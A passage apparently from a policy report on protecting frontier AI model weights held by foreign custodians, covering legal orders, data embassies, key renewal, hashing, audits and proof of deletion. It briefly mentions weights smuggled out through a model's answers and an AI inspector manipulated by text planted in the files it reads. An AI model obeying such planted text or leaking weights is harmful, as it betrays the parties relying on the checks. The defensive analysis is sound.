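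Even a close ally can try to override encryption. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data, the company stopped offering its strongest protection for iCloud backups to new users in Britain instead of weakening it. A developer could respond to a similar order by withdrawing its key, but the copy of the weights in Britain would then be useless to the host as well as the government.

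The developer would mostly be relying on Britain's reasons not to take the weights. If Britain took them, it would risk its access to later models and to American intelligence for a file that might be outdated within a year. This is a strong deterrent in peacetime, but it would be weaker if the United States had already cut Britain off, because Britain would have less to lose.

### A commercial partner with its own ambitions

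Some potential custodians also want to compete with the developers whose weights they might hold. Any company that sells computing power and also builds models would have a use for a better model's weights. Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, plans to have three gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of it and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns the rest, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, describes an ecosystem of "infrastructure, compute, models and applications" in Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Neither report mentions Humain holding closed American weights, and there is no sign that the company would misuse them.

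A company like this has good reasons to behave well, because it needs more chips and newer models and wants foreign customers to trust its data centres. A raid on a customer's machines would endanger all of that, so the developer should worry more about small requests that each have a reasonable explanation. The custodian's engineers might ask for debugging access to fix a fault, or for permission to fine-tune the model in Arabic and keep the result. A full fine-tuned copy contains nearly everything in the original (see the first section).

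The developer can refuse such requests more easily if its own staff do the repairs and approve every software change from its home country. It can also supply the custodian's fine-tuned version through the same sealed hardware. Suing a state-owned custodian in a local court is harder, because the developer would in effect be suing part of the government. Arbitration outside the custodian's country helps, as long as the custodian has assets outside that country.

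### A state that demands the machines

If officials arrive at a data centre and order the custodian to hand over the machines that hold a model, what they get depends mainly on whether the model is running.

If the servers are off and the decryption key is held abroad, officials who obtain the weights file cannot read it, and the developer can destroy the key the same day.

If the model is running, readable weights are in the chips' protected memory. The officials have to keep the power on, because the memory loses its contents soon after the power fails. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so they would probably occupy the building instead of trying to move the rack. The developer can stop sending renewals, which leaves the state's specialists at most one renewal interval, such as five minutes or 24 hours, to defeat the hardware. They could have practised beforehand on identical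 chips of their own.

A secret order would be more dangerous than a raid. The government could order the custodian to let government specialists in, keep the service running and say nothing to the developer. The renewals would continue and the network traffic would look normal, so the specialists could spend months trying to extract the weights. None of the controls in the table reliably prevents this. The developer's best protections are chips that can withstand physical attack and its own staff permanently in the room, although the government can send foreign staff home.

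If a host might physically attack the chips, a developer should keep the weights out of the country. Better hardware may eventually change that advice, but as long as researchers keep publishing physical attacks on current chips, keeping a frontier model's weights there would be too risky.

### Court orders and the US CLOUD Act

Most demands for data arrive as ordinary legal documents. A prosecutor investigating fraud might ask a court for everything on a server, without knowing or caring that a model is stored there. The court can order a local custodian to produce what it possesses or controls, and can fine the company or jail its managers if they refuse. It may also forbid the company to tell the developer.

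A contract can require the custodian to give notice where the law allows it, challenge a court order that is too broad and disclose as little as possible. These terms help, but the court still decides what the custodian must hand over. Encryption protects the weights more dependably, because a custodian that has only the encrypted file can obey the order in full without revealing anything about them.

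American companies abroad must also obey American courts. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the warrant did not reach data outside the United States, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court could rule. The Act requires providers of communications and remote computing services to preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.

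Under the Act, officials still need a warrant or another suitable legal order to obtain data held in foreign data centres, and they gain no new power to make a provider decrypt it. The Act covers the contents of communications and records about customers. A weights file that a developer uploads for storage probably counts as stored content. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that the cloud company itself operates and sells, though American courts have other ways to demand documents that a company controls abroad.

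The Act changes little about the secrecy of an American developer's own weights, because the US government can already serve an order on the developer at home. It matters more to foreign organisations that use American providers. A French developer that stores its model with an American cloud company in Frankfurt puts the model within reach of an American warrant. A host ministry that uses an American company's local data centre exposes its questions, the answers and perhaps its own fine-tuned version of the model in the same way.

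The host country may also forbid a disclosure that an American court orders, leaving the company to break one law or the other. The United States has agreements on such requests with Britain and Australia under the CLOUD Act. Where an agreement exists, a provider can in some cases ask an American court to cancel an order that conflicts with the partner country's law. Elsewhere, it has to rely on judges' willingness to respect foreign law. A custodian without the key is again in the easiest position, since it can give the same unreadable file to both courts.

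### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A treaty can rule out some of these orders. Estonia runs much of its government online and wanted copies of important records outside its territory. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep them in a data centre there. The text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill for Luxembourg's parliament to approve the agreement.

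People call the site a data embassy, but the bill's explanatory note says that it is not an embassy in law. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects real embassies, does not apply to it. The two countries wrote similar protections into their own agreement:

- The premises: Luxembourg's police, courts and soldiers may not search them or enter without Estonia's approval. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action.
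- The equipment: Machines and licences that Estonia owns and puts there are immune "from every form of legal process", so a creditor cannot have them seized.
- The data: Everything Estonia stores there counts as Estonian state archives, which nobody may search or requisition. Estonia may also encrypt its communications and send material by diplomatic courier.
- Security: Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own. The explanatory note promises physical security to NATO standards.
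- Ending the agreement: Either side must give 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg may hand the data and machines only to Estonia's authorised representative.

Patrick Houtsch, the head of Luxembourg's government computing centre, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia could have used a public cloud but would not have had the same guarantees. He was right about the law, because a cloud customer's files are subject to the orders described above, while Luxembourg has promised not to issue such orders for Estonia's files.

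The immunity has limits. According to the explanatory note, the agreement gives no privileges to individuals, so it would not protect an Estonian technician who knew a password from a Luxembourg court. The agreement also binds only the two countries, so an American court could still send an order to an American company that operated the machines. If Luxembourg broke its promise, Estonia could take the dispute to three arbitrators, but each side would have two months to appoint its own arbitrator, and a file can be copied in far less time.

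### Whether a data embassy could shelter weights

As written, the Estonian agreement would not protect a private developer's model, because it covers data that Estonia stores on its own equipment. A similar agreement could protect an American developer's model if the US government bought the machines and stored the weights itself. The government would then be the custodian, as Los Alamos is for o3, and the developer would have to trust it with the weights.

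The purpose is also different. Estonia keeps its records in Luxembourg for its own use, and Luxembourg has no need to read them, whereas a host that accepts a frontier model usually wants to run it. The Estonian agreement forbids uses of the premises that conflict with its purpose of hosting Estonian data and systems, so it probably would not allow a chatbot for Luxembourg's ministries. The Estonian precedent does not prevent two governments from writing a new treaty that names the developer, covers its machines and allows the host's officials to send questions from outside the room.

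Such a treaty would be most useful with a host government that follows the law. It would stop a routine warrant, a tax dispute or a creditor's claim from exposing the weights, and it would give the custodian's lawyers a clear reason to refuse access. If the government were willing to break the treaty, the developer could rely only on its existing encryption and hardware protections.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would come closer to what a developer needs, because it would allow foreign law to govern three kinds of data centre, or "hub", inside the kingdom. The country's communications regulator opened a consultation on the draft on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

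A private hub would operate for a foreign government under that government's law. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* compares its privileges to those of a diplomatic mission, including immunity for staff, which the Luxembourg agreement does not provide. But according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, a private hub could host only the foreign state's own data. A company's weights would probably not qualify.

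In an extended hub, a foreign company would host data and services under its home country's law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this would need an agreement between the two governments, and the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and good security practice. This type of hub seems the best fit for an American developer or cloud company. The US government would have to guarantee the company's compliance, so it would at least have a reason to check.

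A virtual hub would be simpler. A service provider could choose a foreign country's law to govern its customers' content, which Pinsent Masons says would include software and data. A developer that rented storage there could plausibly count its weights as customer content. But a choice of law determines which rules a court applies. It does not by itself stop the police from entering a building, so it is not equivalent to the immunity of a private hub.

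The protection could also end early. Yates reports in *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* that the kingdom could revoke agreements or approvals in its national interest or for diplomatic reasons. Virtual hubs would have a transition of 120 days, while Estonia would have two years. Either period is long enough to remove a file, but removing it would not rule out remaining copies.

Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, but interest in the idea has spread. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, offers a framework for negotiating such sites. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* lists its five headings: political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules.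 For model weights, the most important item under these headings would be where the key is kept.

### Serving a country from home

A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the weights in its own country and letting foreign customers use the model over the internet. Foreign courts and police can then seize only the customers' own records. The developer can fix faults, replace the model and suspend an abusive user without asking anyone abroad.

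Speed is seldom a good reason to store the weights abroad. Riyadh is about 11,000 kilometres from Washington, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A question and its answer therefore spend at least 0.11 seconds in transit, and indirect cables and switching add some delay. A person who already waits several seconds for an answer will not notice. The delay matters more for live speech, or for an AI agent that calls the model hundreds of times in a row, because 500 calls add at least 55 seconds.

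The host's stronger objections concern its own secrets and the reliability of the service. A ministry must send its questions abroad, where the developer or its government may be able to read them. Protected hardware can reduce that risk, but the ministry then has to rely on foreign hardware in a foreign building, as the developer would if the host held the weights. A damaged cable can interrupt the service, and so can a foreign government, as happened to Fable 5's users in June 2026.

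A local copy keeps users' questions in the country, and a small satellite link can carry the renewals if the main cables are damaged. But if the copy needs those renewals to keep running, the host could spend a large sum on a data centre and still depend on Washington as much as before.

### Belfield's two options for an alliance

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would share the cost of training frontier models at a secure site in the United States. He describes two ways to distribute a finished model. In the first, users in all member countries access it through an interface at the central project. In the second, the project sends the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which may adapt the model and offer it to local users.

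He recognises that the interface is more secure and offers less opportunity for misuse. He says the second option could reduce delays and would suit members that want the weights themselves, but it requires sufficiently secure systems. Each new site adds risk. If every site had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year (an invented figure) and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of eleven sites lost them would be about 20%.

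Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors would monitor the licensed entities to prevent copying and dangerous fine-tuning, as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. The comparison is useful for dividing responsibilities but understates the technical problem. Power-station fuel needs much more enrichment to make a bomb, while a readable weights file is ready to use. Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing it, but copying a weights file leaves the original intact. Encrypted weights that open only inside sealed hardware would be closer to reactor fuel.

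Belfield expects the US government to make most of the partnership's decisions, while allies can express their views and have the right to leave if they are unhappy. An ally that left would lose the model at once under the first option, but might still have a working copy under the second. That possibility would strengthen its position in any earlier disagreement. Allies therefore have a political reason to prefer the second option, and Washington has one to prefer the first.

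### What possession is worth to the host

The host's need for reliable access deserves as much weight as the developer's wish for secrecy. Hospitals, banks and cyber-defence teams cannot depend on a service that may be withdrawn without warning, and a developer's assurances mean little if its government can overrule them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares frontier AI with the American GPS satellites. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because nobody could guarantee that GPS would always be available.

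Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, distinguish between relying on a foreign-operated service and having a model that a country can run itself. They advise governments to store weights locally as a fallback, with enough computing power to run them. They consider a hosted service an inadequate fallback because a supplier or government can close it as easily as the original. They estimate that domestic infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing to train frontier models.

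A country that downloads a model's weights as a backup cannot use them without suitable machines. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the openly published Kimi K3, recommends running the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on at least 64 accelerators. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend regular tests in which important services switch from the foreign model to the local one.

Their fallback can be an openly published model or a licensed one. A published model has no secret to protect and no developer whose permission can lapse, so most of the custody problem disappears. The drawback is lower capability, at least for some work. In a joint British and American evaluation from July 2026, the published model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten, though the evaluators had switched off those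 models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The gap would matter to a defender who wants to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

A closed model under licence would narrow that gap, but Woodward and Rogoyski do not explain how its developer could keep the weights secret while leaving the host able to run them. The renewal interval offers a partial compromise. If each renewal lets a local copy run for 30 days, and the developer renews it daily, the host always has almost 30 days to switch to its fallback after a cut-off. The hardware would enforce the notice period that Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate, even if the developer's own government ordered an immediate stop.

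A host that seized the machines would have the same 30 days. A developer might accept that risk with a close ally whose site it trusted, but elsewhere allow only five minutes or no local copy at all. Some hosts will find these limits insulting. They are usually better off using the frontier model from abroad while it is available and keeping a published model running at home, since neither requires the developer to trust them with secret weights.

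## Checking that a custodian keeps to the terms

Once a custodian holds a copy of the weights, the developer and its government need a way to check whether the custodian is keeping its promises. An honest custodian needs this too, because otherwise it can't rebut a false accusation. Depending on the agreement, a custodian may have to prove up to five things, which often require different evidence.

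| Claim | Best available check | Whom the parties must trust | What a cheating custodian could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is the agreed one | Compare its hash with one that the developer signed | The developer, and whoever computes the new hash | Show the inspector the right file and run a different one |
| Only approved software ran it | Attestation before the broker releases the key | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the software | Attack the chip, or exploit a flaw in the approved software |
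| It was used only as agreed | Tamper-evident logs, compared with the chips' total running time | Whoever or whatever writes the log entries, and the auditors | Disguise forbidden work as permitted work, or do it on machines nobody audits |
| No other copy exists | Confine the weights to a few monitored sites from the start | The guards and inspectors at every site | Keep a copy from before the monitoring began or from a lapse in it |
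| A copy was deleted | Destroy every copy of its key | Whoever held the key | Keep readable weights extracted earlier |

Checks on the file, the software and how the weights are used can start from something that exists, such as a drive or a log. Claims about copies are much harder to check because they concern things that should not exist.

### Fingerprints and signed models

A hash, which identifies a program in an attestation, can also identify a file of weights. The common algorithm SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a trillion changes the hash just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A simpler check, such as the sum of all the weights, would be easy to defeat, because a cheat could raise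 one weight and lower another by the same amount.

To sign a model, the developer hashes the weights file before delivery and signs the hash with a private key. Suppose the signed hash begins 2cf24dba. If an inspector hashes the custodian's file a year later and gets the same 64 characters, the file is the one the developer signed. If the result begins 185f8db3, the file has changed, but the inspector can't tell how much. Either one damaged spot on a drive or a retraining that removed every safeguard would produce an unrelated hash.

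According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Weight Custody Manifest has an optional link to an open standard for signing models, so that the signature and the manifest refer to the same weights. The signature shows who vouched for the file. The broker separately decides whether a particular machine may open it.

An inspector can check that a custodian still has the weights by sending a fresh random number and asking for the hash of that number followed by the whole file, which nobody can compute without the file. Asking for the hash of the file alone isn't enough, because a custodian that had replaced the file could have saved the old 32-byte hash and repeat it. Hashing a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. A correct answer shows that the custodian can reach a complete copy, but not which drive the copy is on or whether the model now in use was loaded from it.

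Protected hardware has to hash the weights as it loads them and sign the result to show that the running model matches the file, as it could for outside testers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate this method's feasibility as "medium" and estimate that it needed one to four more years of work at the time. They examine how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's promises, so they assume a cheater with a state's resources.

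Some agreements will let the custodian fine-tune the model, so its hash will be expected to change. Scher and Thiergart suggest cryptographically secure audit trails, which record each version of a model and how it was derived from the previous one. An inspector could use such a trail to confirm that a model differs from the original only by a small, permitted amount of training. The trail is reliable only if the hardware, firmware and software that write it are all sound, and Scher and Thiergart count ensuring this among the unsolved problems.

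### Evidence about the software

An attestation covers only the machine that signed it. If the custodian extracts the weights and runs them on a second server, the first server's attestations will still show compliance.

Scher and Thiergart were cautious about the chips of 2024. Nvidia's confidential computing worked on only one H100 at a time, Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, and AI chips in general had not been tested enough in the real world to inspire confidence. Newer products may have removed the single-chip limit. Physical attacks published since 2025 suggest that the caution about tampering was justified.

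Governments that don't trust the hardware could send inspectors to watch the model being loaded and run. But an inspector may struggle to confirm that the code shown on screen is the code that is running.

### Logs and missing chip-hours

An agreement on use might limit who can send questions, for what purposes, and whether anyone may train the model further. The custodian can record all this in a log, but it could also edit the log afterwards. A chain of hashes makes such edits visible:

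1. Monday's entry reads "ministry, 400 questions". Its hash is A.
2. Tuesday's entry reads "ministry, 380 questions, A". Its hash is B.
3. Wednesday's entry reads "hospital, 150 questions, B". Its hash is C.

If the custodian later changes Monday's 400 to 300, hashes A, B and C all change. A developer that received C on Wednesday evening will notice that the log no longer matches it. Someone other than the custodian has to keep the latest hash, because otherwise the custodian can recompute the whole chain without being detected.

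The chain protects an entry only after someone has written it. If the custodian's staff record a weapons question as a hospital query, the false entry is as well protected as the true ones. It is better to have the approved software write the log, though it can only log what passes through it.

An auditor can look for unlogged work by comparing the log with the amount of work the machines could have done, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. For example, a site with 64 chips has 46,080 chip-hours available over 30 days. If the log accounts for 43,000, the remaining 3,080 are enough to run the whole installation for two days, and the custodian has to show that the chips were idle or under repair during that time. The auditor can also rerun a random sample of the logged jobs to check that they match their descriptions.

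Computation totals are less exact in practice. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job that the operator declares as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could hide a lot of work in that margin. Repeating the jobs to check them also requires a second machine that both sides trust, with its own copy of the weights and the users' questions.

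Two proposals from November 2026 would apply this kind of bookkeeping to whole AI companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, sets out the details. Each company would keep a database recording every job's chip-hours, type, user, model and data.

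Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, since companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even then, though this figure is based on a design rather than a trial. That may be accurate enough for their purpose, because in their example a company cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its computing. It would be far too inaccurate for custody, because 6% of a 10,000-chip site is 600 chips, enough to run nine copies of a model that needs 64 chips.

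Lifland also identifies the general way to evade such schemes, which is to use computers that nobody is effectively monitoring. A custodian could do the forbidden work at any other data centre that it or its government can use, and an audit of the agreed site, however thorough, would find nothing wrong.

Hardware limits could replace some of this record-keeping. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside, which can carry a model's answers but not the traffic of a training run spread over many sites. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But the custodian could still fine-tune a model on those 128 chips.

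In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a stricter limit, a chip that can run existing models but is impractical for training new ones. One of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told the magazine Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could be set to run only approved models. The proposal is meant to support a pause of perhaps ten years in training frontier models, but a data centre with only these chips would also suit an agreement that forbids the custodian to alter the weights. Because the limit is built into the chips, it would not apply to a copy of the weights moved to ordinary ones.

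Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 18 November 2026) that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". A custody agreement could separate these three tasks. The approved software would produce the evidence, the custodian would have to send it to the developer and both governments, and an auditor whom the custodian neither chose nor paid would test a sample. This arrangement suits continuing processes, such as answering questions or updating software. It is much less useful against a single act of copying, which takes minutes and need not be part of any process the auditors examine.

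### Visits, seals and cameras

Governments have argued before about how many inspections are enough. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed over procedures and the wording of the treaty. The ban they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the tests the United States had wanted inspectors for.

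Random inspections can catch lasting violations, such as an extra group of users or an unauthorized server, and more visits improve the odds. Suppose a custodian breaks the rules for 30 days in a year and inspectors arrive on days chosen at random. Each visit has a 335 in 365 chance of missing the violation, so three visits catch it with a probability of about 23%, seven with about 45%, and weekly visits with about 99%. But copying a terabyte to a drive at one gigabyte per second takes only about 17 minutes, and no realistic number of surprise visits is likely to coincide with that. Detecting copying therefore requires continuous monitoring.

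Seals are the cheapest way to check that a custodian keeps to the terms. An inspector puts a tag on a rack or over an unused socket, and anyone who opens the rack or uses the socket has to break the tag. Good seals have a random pattern, such as a tangle of optical fibres, which the inspector photographs so that a forger can't substitute another seal. A broken seal shows that someone opened the rack but not what they did there, and a custodian can usually offer an innocent reason, such as a failed fan. The agreement should therefore require the custodian to report each opening before it happens.

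Cameras can show what a technician did after breaking the seal. Each camera needs its own key to sign and date its pictures, so that the custodian can't replay old footage. Cameras can't see data travelling along a cable, so the inspectors also need a meter on the outgoing line. If the log accounts for 2 gigabytes of answers in a month and the meter recorded 40, somebody has to explain the difference. The meter works best with a limit on outbound data, because discrepancies stand out more when the total is small. It misses data sent over a cable that bypasses it, so the inspectors have to trace the wiring periodically.

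Resident inspectors can follow up a broken seal or an odd meter reading within minutes instead of weeks. Their presence also makes it harder for the custodian to plan around a visit. But inspectors who work beside the same staff for years may become too trusting, and the host can send them home.

None of this equipment needs to be invented. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Belfield proposes starting gradually, with unique identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips, followed by a chain of custody with random audits. Belfield separately proposes trial inspections of data centres. These plans are for chips, which inspectors can count, and a custody agreement would also have to cover the drives and the network.

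It is less clear what an auditor of AI security should test. In the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, the specialists ranked developing auditing protocols seventh in importance among their priorities, which suggests that existing protocols are inadequate. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the agenda discloses this conflict of interest. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs that the conflict had influenced the recommendations. A custody agreement would need similar care, because an auditor that hopes to keep a custodian as a client has a reason to be less thorough.

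### Why nobody can count the copies

Nuclear inspectors check whether material is missing by drawing up a balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and has 102 at the end, 3 kilograms are missing. The plant may have lost them in its pipes, or someone may have taken them.

An inventory balance cannot detect unauthorized copying of model weights. If a custodian starts the year with one copy, receives none, ships none and ends with one, the balance shows nothing missing. The result would be the same if an employee had made ten more copies in March and taken them home.

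Nuclear accounting is also imperfect. A large plant may handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras too. They also look for signs of undeclared plants by comparing a country's reports with their inspections and other information. A reactor or enrichment plant is a building that consumes power and needs unusual supplies, which makes it easier to detect than a spare copy of a model on a pocket-sized drive.

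*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. Finding one hidden copy disproves a custodian's claim that there are no others, but finding nothing doesn't prove the claim. Even a search made in good faith changes the odds very little if it would probably miss a copy. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden copy, and that a search would have a 20% chance of finding an existing one. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden copy falls only to 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8%.

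People are a better source of evidence than physical searches, since somebody usually knows about a secret copy. Scher and Thiergart recommend protecting whistleblowers, for example with guarantees of asylum, and giving them ways to report that withstand heavy state surveillance. International inspectors would also have the right to interview staff in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. Scher and Thiergart rate both methods as highly feasible within a year, among the best ratings in the study. Both methods depend on several people knowing about the copy, so there may be no one to report an engineer who made one for himself.

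A hidden copy is also of limited use without enough chips to run it, and chips can be counted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and verify the caps by tracking AI chips. Scher and Thiergart likewise prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Chip tracking may make it harder to use a stolen copy. But it won't reveal a copy that someone is storing to sell, and a custodian that lawfully owns thousands of chips for other work could run a hidden copy on those.

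### Confining the weights to a few known sites

If nobody can count the copies, the alternative is to show that none could have been made. Scher and Thiergart reach the same conclusion by asking how a government could check that every use of a model follows agreed rules. They say it would have to know about every running copy and confirm that each has the required oversight. They think the most promising way to know about every copy is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a small number of others, and to monitor those places closely.

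Developers usually secure weights against theft by outsiders. Under a treaty, the security must also hold against the developer itself and the country that runs the data centre, including the people who own the building, and foreign inspectors must be able to confirm that it does. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need continuous monitoring and perhaps shared work on security between the countries involved.

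The study rates the feasibility as "medium" and estimates that research and development would take one to five years, though it calls such estimates rough. Five years from November 2024, when the study was written, is late 2029, close to the draft SL5 standard's target of 2028 or 2029. The estimate excludes the time governments would take to agree and assumes that they are strongly committed from the beginning.

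Confinement can provide proof only about weights that have been guarded since the end of training, so it is already too late to use it for many models. If a cloud company sells a model from a dozen regions, no one can show afterward that each site was secure on every day since delivery. Governments that want to use confinement have to choose the model and the sites before anyone moves the first copy.

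The study also looks at ways to tell where a model runs without confining the file. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, as in the key release schemes described earlier, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips are secure enough. Tamper-resistant controls on nearly all the world's AI chips might take two to six years to develop, and they think gaps in coverage would probably prevent strong guarantees.

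A more speculative idea is to send most of the model anywhere but keep one small part, such as a single layer, in a monitored data centre, so that every use has to pass through the centre. The missing part would have to be very hard to reproduce. The arrangement would also be slow, because a model produces one token at a time and each token would need a round trip to the centre. A round trip between Riyadh and Washington takes at least 0.11 seconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take at least 110 seconds.

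Public tests so far have examined single parts of such a system. The Weight Custody Manifest example tested whether a broker refuses the wrong software, and Rinberg and colleagues tested whether weights could be smuggled out in a model's answers. A trial of confinement would need a real site with real staff and people trying to cheat. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. It also suggested using US talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures. If the trials and talks were combined, each side could learn what evidence the other would accept before anything important depended on it.

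### Proving that a copy is gone

A custodian can prove that it destroyed a drive by shredding it in front of the developer. It can also prove, without destroying a machine, that the machine no longer holds the weights. Suppose the machine has two terabytes of storage. The developer fills all of it with random digits, then sends a fresh random number and asks for the hash of that number followed by the digits. A machine that had secretly kept a terabyte of weights would have had no room for half the digits, so it couldn't compute the hash.

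This method works only if the developer knows how much storage the machine has. Solid-state drives normally have more memory than their labels state, and a rigged machine could pass the digits to a larger one over a hidden connection. Like shredding, the method also does not check any other drives.

Destroying the key avoids the search, as in the example of the talks that collapsed after 200 days. It can stand in for deleting the file only if several things are true:

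- The key was random. If a program derived it from a password or a master key, someone can derive it again.
- Nobody has another copy of the key.
- Every copy of the weights outside the developer's own premises used that key. A readable copy, or one under another key, is unaffected.
- The cipher stays secure for as long as the model is worth stealing.
- If several parties held shares of the key, enough shares are gone. In a two-of-three scheme, two of the three holders have to destroy theirs, and each has to believe the other.

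If the developer has never let the key out of a sealed device, it doesn't have to trust the custodian at all. But once the custodian has run the model, destroying the key proves that the weights are inaccessible only to the extent that the custodian's chips can rule out earlier copying of the key or the decrypted weights.

A host government may also want proof that the developer didn't keep a spare key, or a treaty might require the developer to give up a model altogether. A sealed device can help with the spare key if it generates the key itself, cannot export it, and signs a record when it erases it, though the government then has to trust the device's maker. The device can't prove that a developer has given up its own model, because the developer had readable weights during training and could have kept an unencrypted copy.

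### Inspecting without learning the weights

To confirm everything, an inspector would need to see the weights, the program and the users' questions, and could then leak any of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". The developer fears a leak of its weights, and the host government fears a leak of what its officials have been asking.

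Part of this checking could use a method from nuclear arms control. When inspectors want to confirm that an object is a warhead, the owner won't let them see detailed measurements because these would reveal the design. Laboratories have therefore built instruments that take the measurements internally and show only a green or red light. A similar device could hash the weights, compare the hash with the agreed one and report only whether the two match.

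Such a device leaks very little, because each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Even 10,000 checks would reveal at most 1,250 bytes, a negligible part of a terabyte of weights. But 256 well-chosen answers would be enough to reveal a 256-bit key, so the device must have no way to reach the key. The custodian will suspect a foreign device of recording the weights, and the inspectors will suspect a local one of always reporting compliance. The two sides could build several devices together, then pick one at random to use and another to take apart, although a flaw in the design would be in all of them.

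A data centre that both sides trust would allow deeper checks, such as repeating some of the logged jobs or fine-tuning the model to look for hidden abilities. Scher and Thiergart admit that building one would be difficult. The inspectors would still have to make sure the model brought there was the right one.

They also suggest a jointly built AI system that would examine sensitive material and report only a harmless conclusion. It could review code or run experiments that no government would open to a foreign official. They estimate that developing it would take one to four years. The weak point is the AI inspector, because a custodian could try to manipulate it with carefully written text in the files it reads, and a system capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy enough.

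Human inspectors are available now. To limit what they can pass on, Scher and Thiergart mention housing them on site and restricting their communication with their home country. An inspector with a good memory could not memorise a terabyte of weights, but could memorise a 64-character key or the outline of an architecture that the developer considers secret. Governments may also find it hard to recruit skilled engineers for a job that restricts their contact with home.

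The choice of building can make checks easier. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres separate from military sites and other computing, so that inspectors can visit without seeing other secrets. They think governments could arrange this within one or two years. The arrangement at Los Alamos, which is the opposite, probably protects OpenAI's model well against theft, but the laboratory seems very unlikely to admit a foreign inspector.

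## What happens when the terms are broken

If an inspection shows that a custodian has let an unauthorised ministry use a model, or has copied the weights to a second building, the developer will want to stop the misuse, obtain compensation and deter other custodians. One remedy will rarely achieve all three. Withholding a key can stop use but provides no compensation, and an award of damages does not remove the copied weights.

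| Remedy | Who can apply it | How fast | Against whom | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the key or a renewal | Whoever runs the key broker | Minutes, or one renewal interval | A custodian that depends on the broker | Stop use |
| Ending updates and new models | Developer | Months, as the copy goes out of date | A custodian that wants newer versions | Deter |
| Ending chip supply | Home government or chip maker | Months or years, as machines age | The custodian, and sometimes its whole country | Deter |
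| Damages, through arbitration or a court | Arbitrators or judges, at the developer's request | Often more than a year, plus collection | Whoever signed the contract | Compensate |
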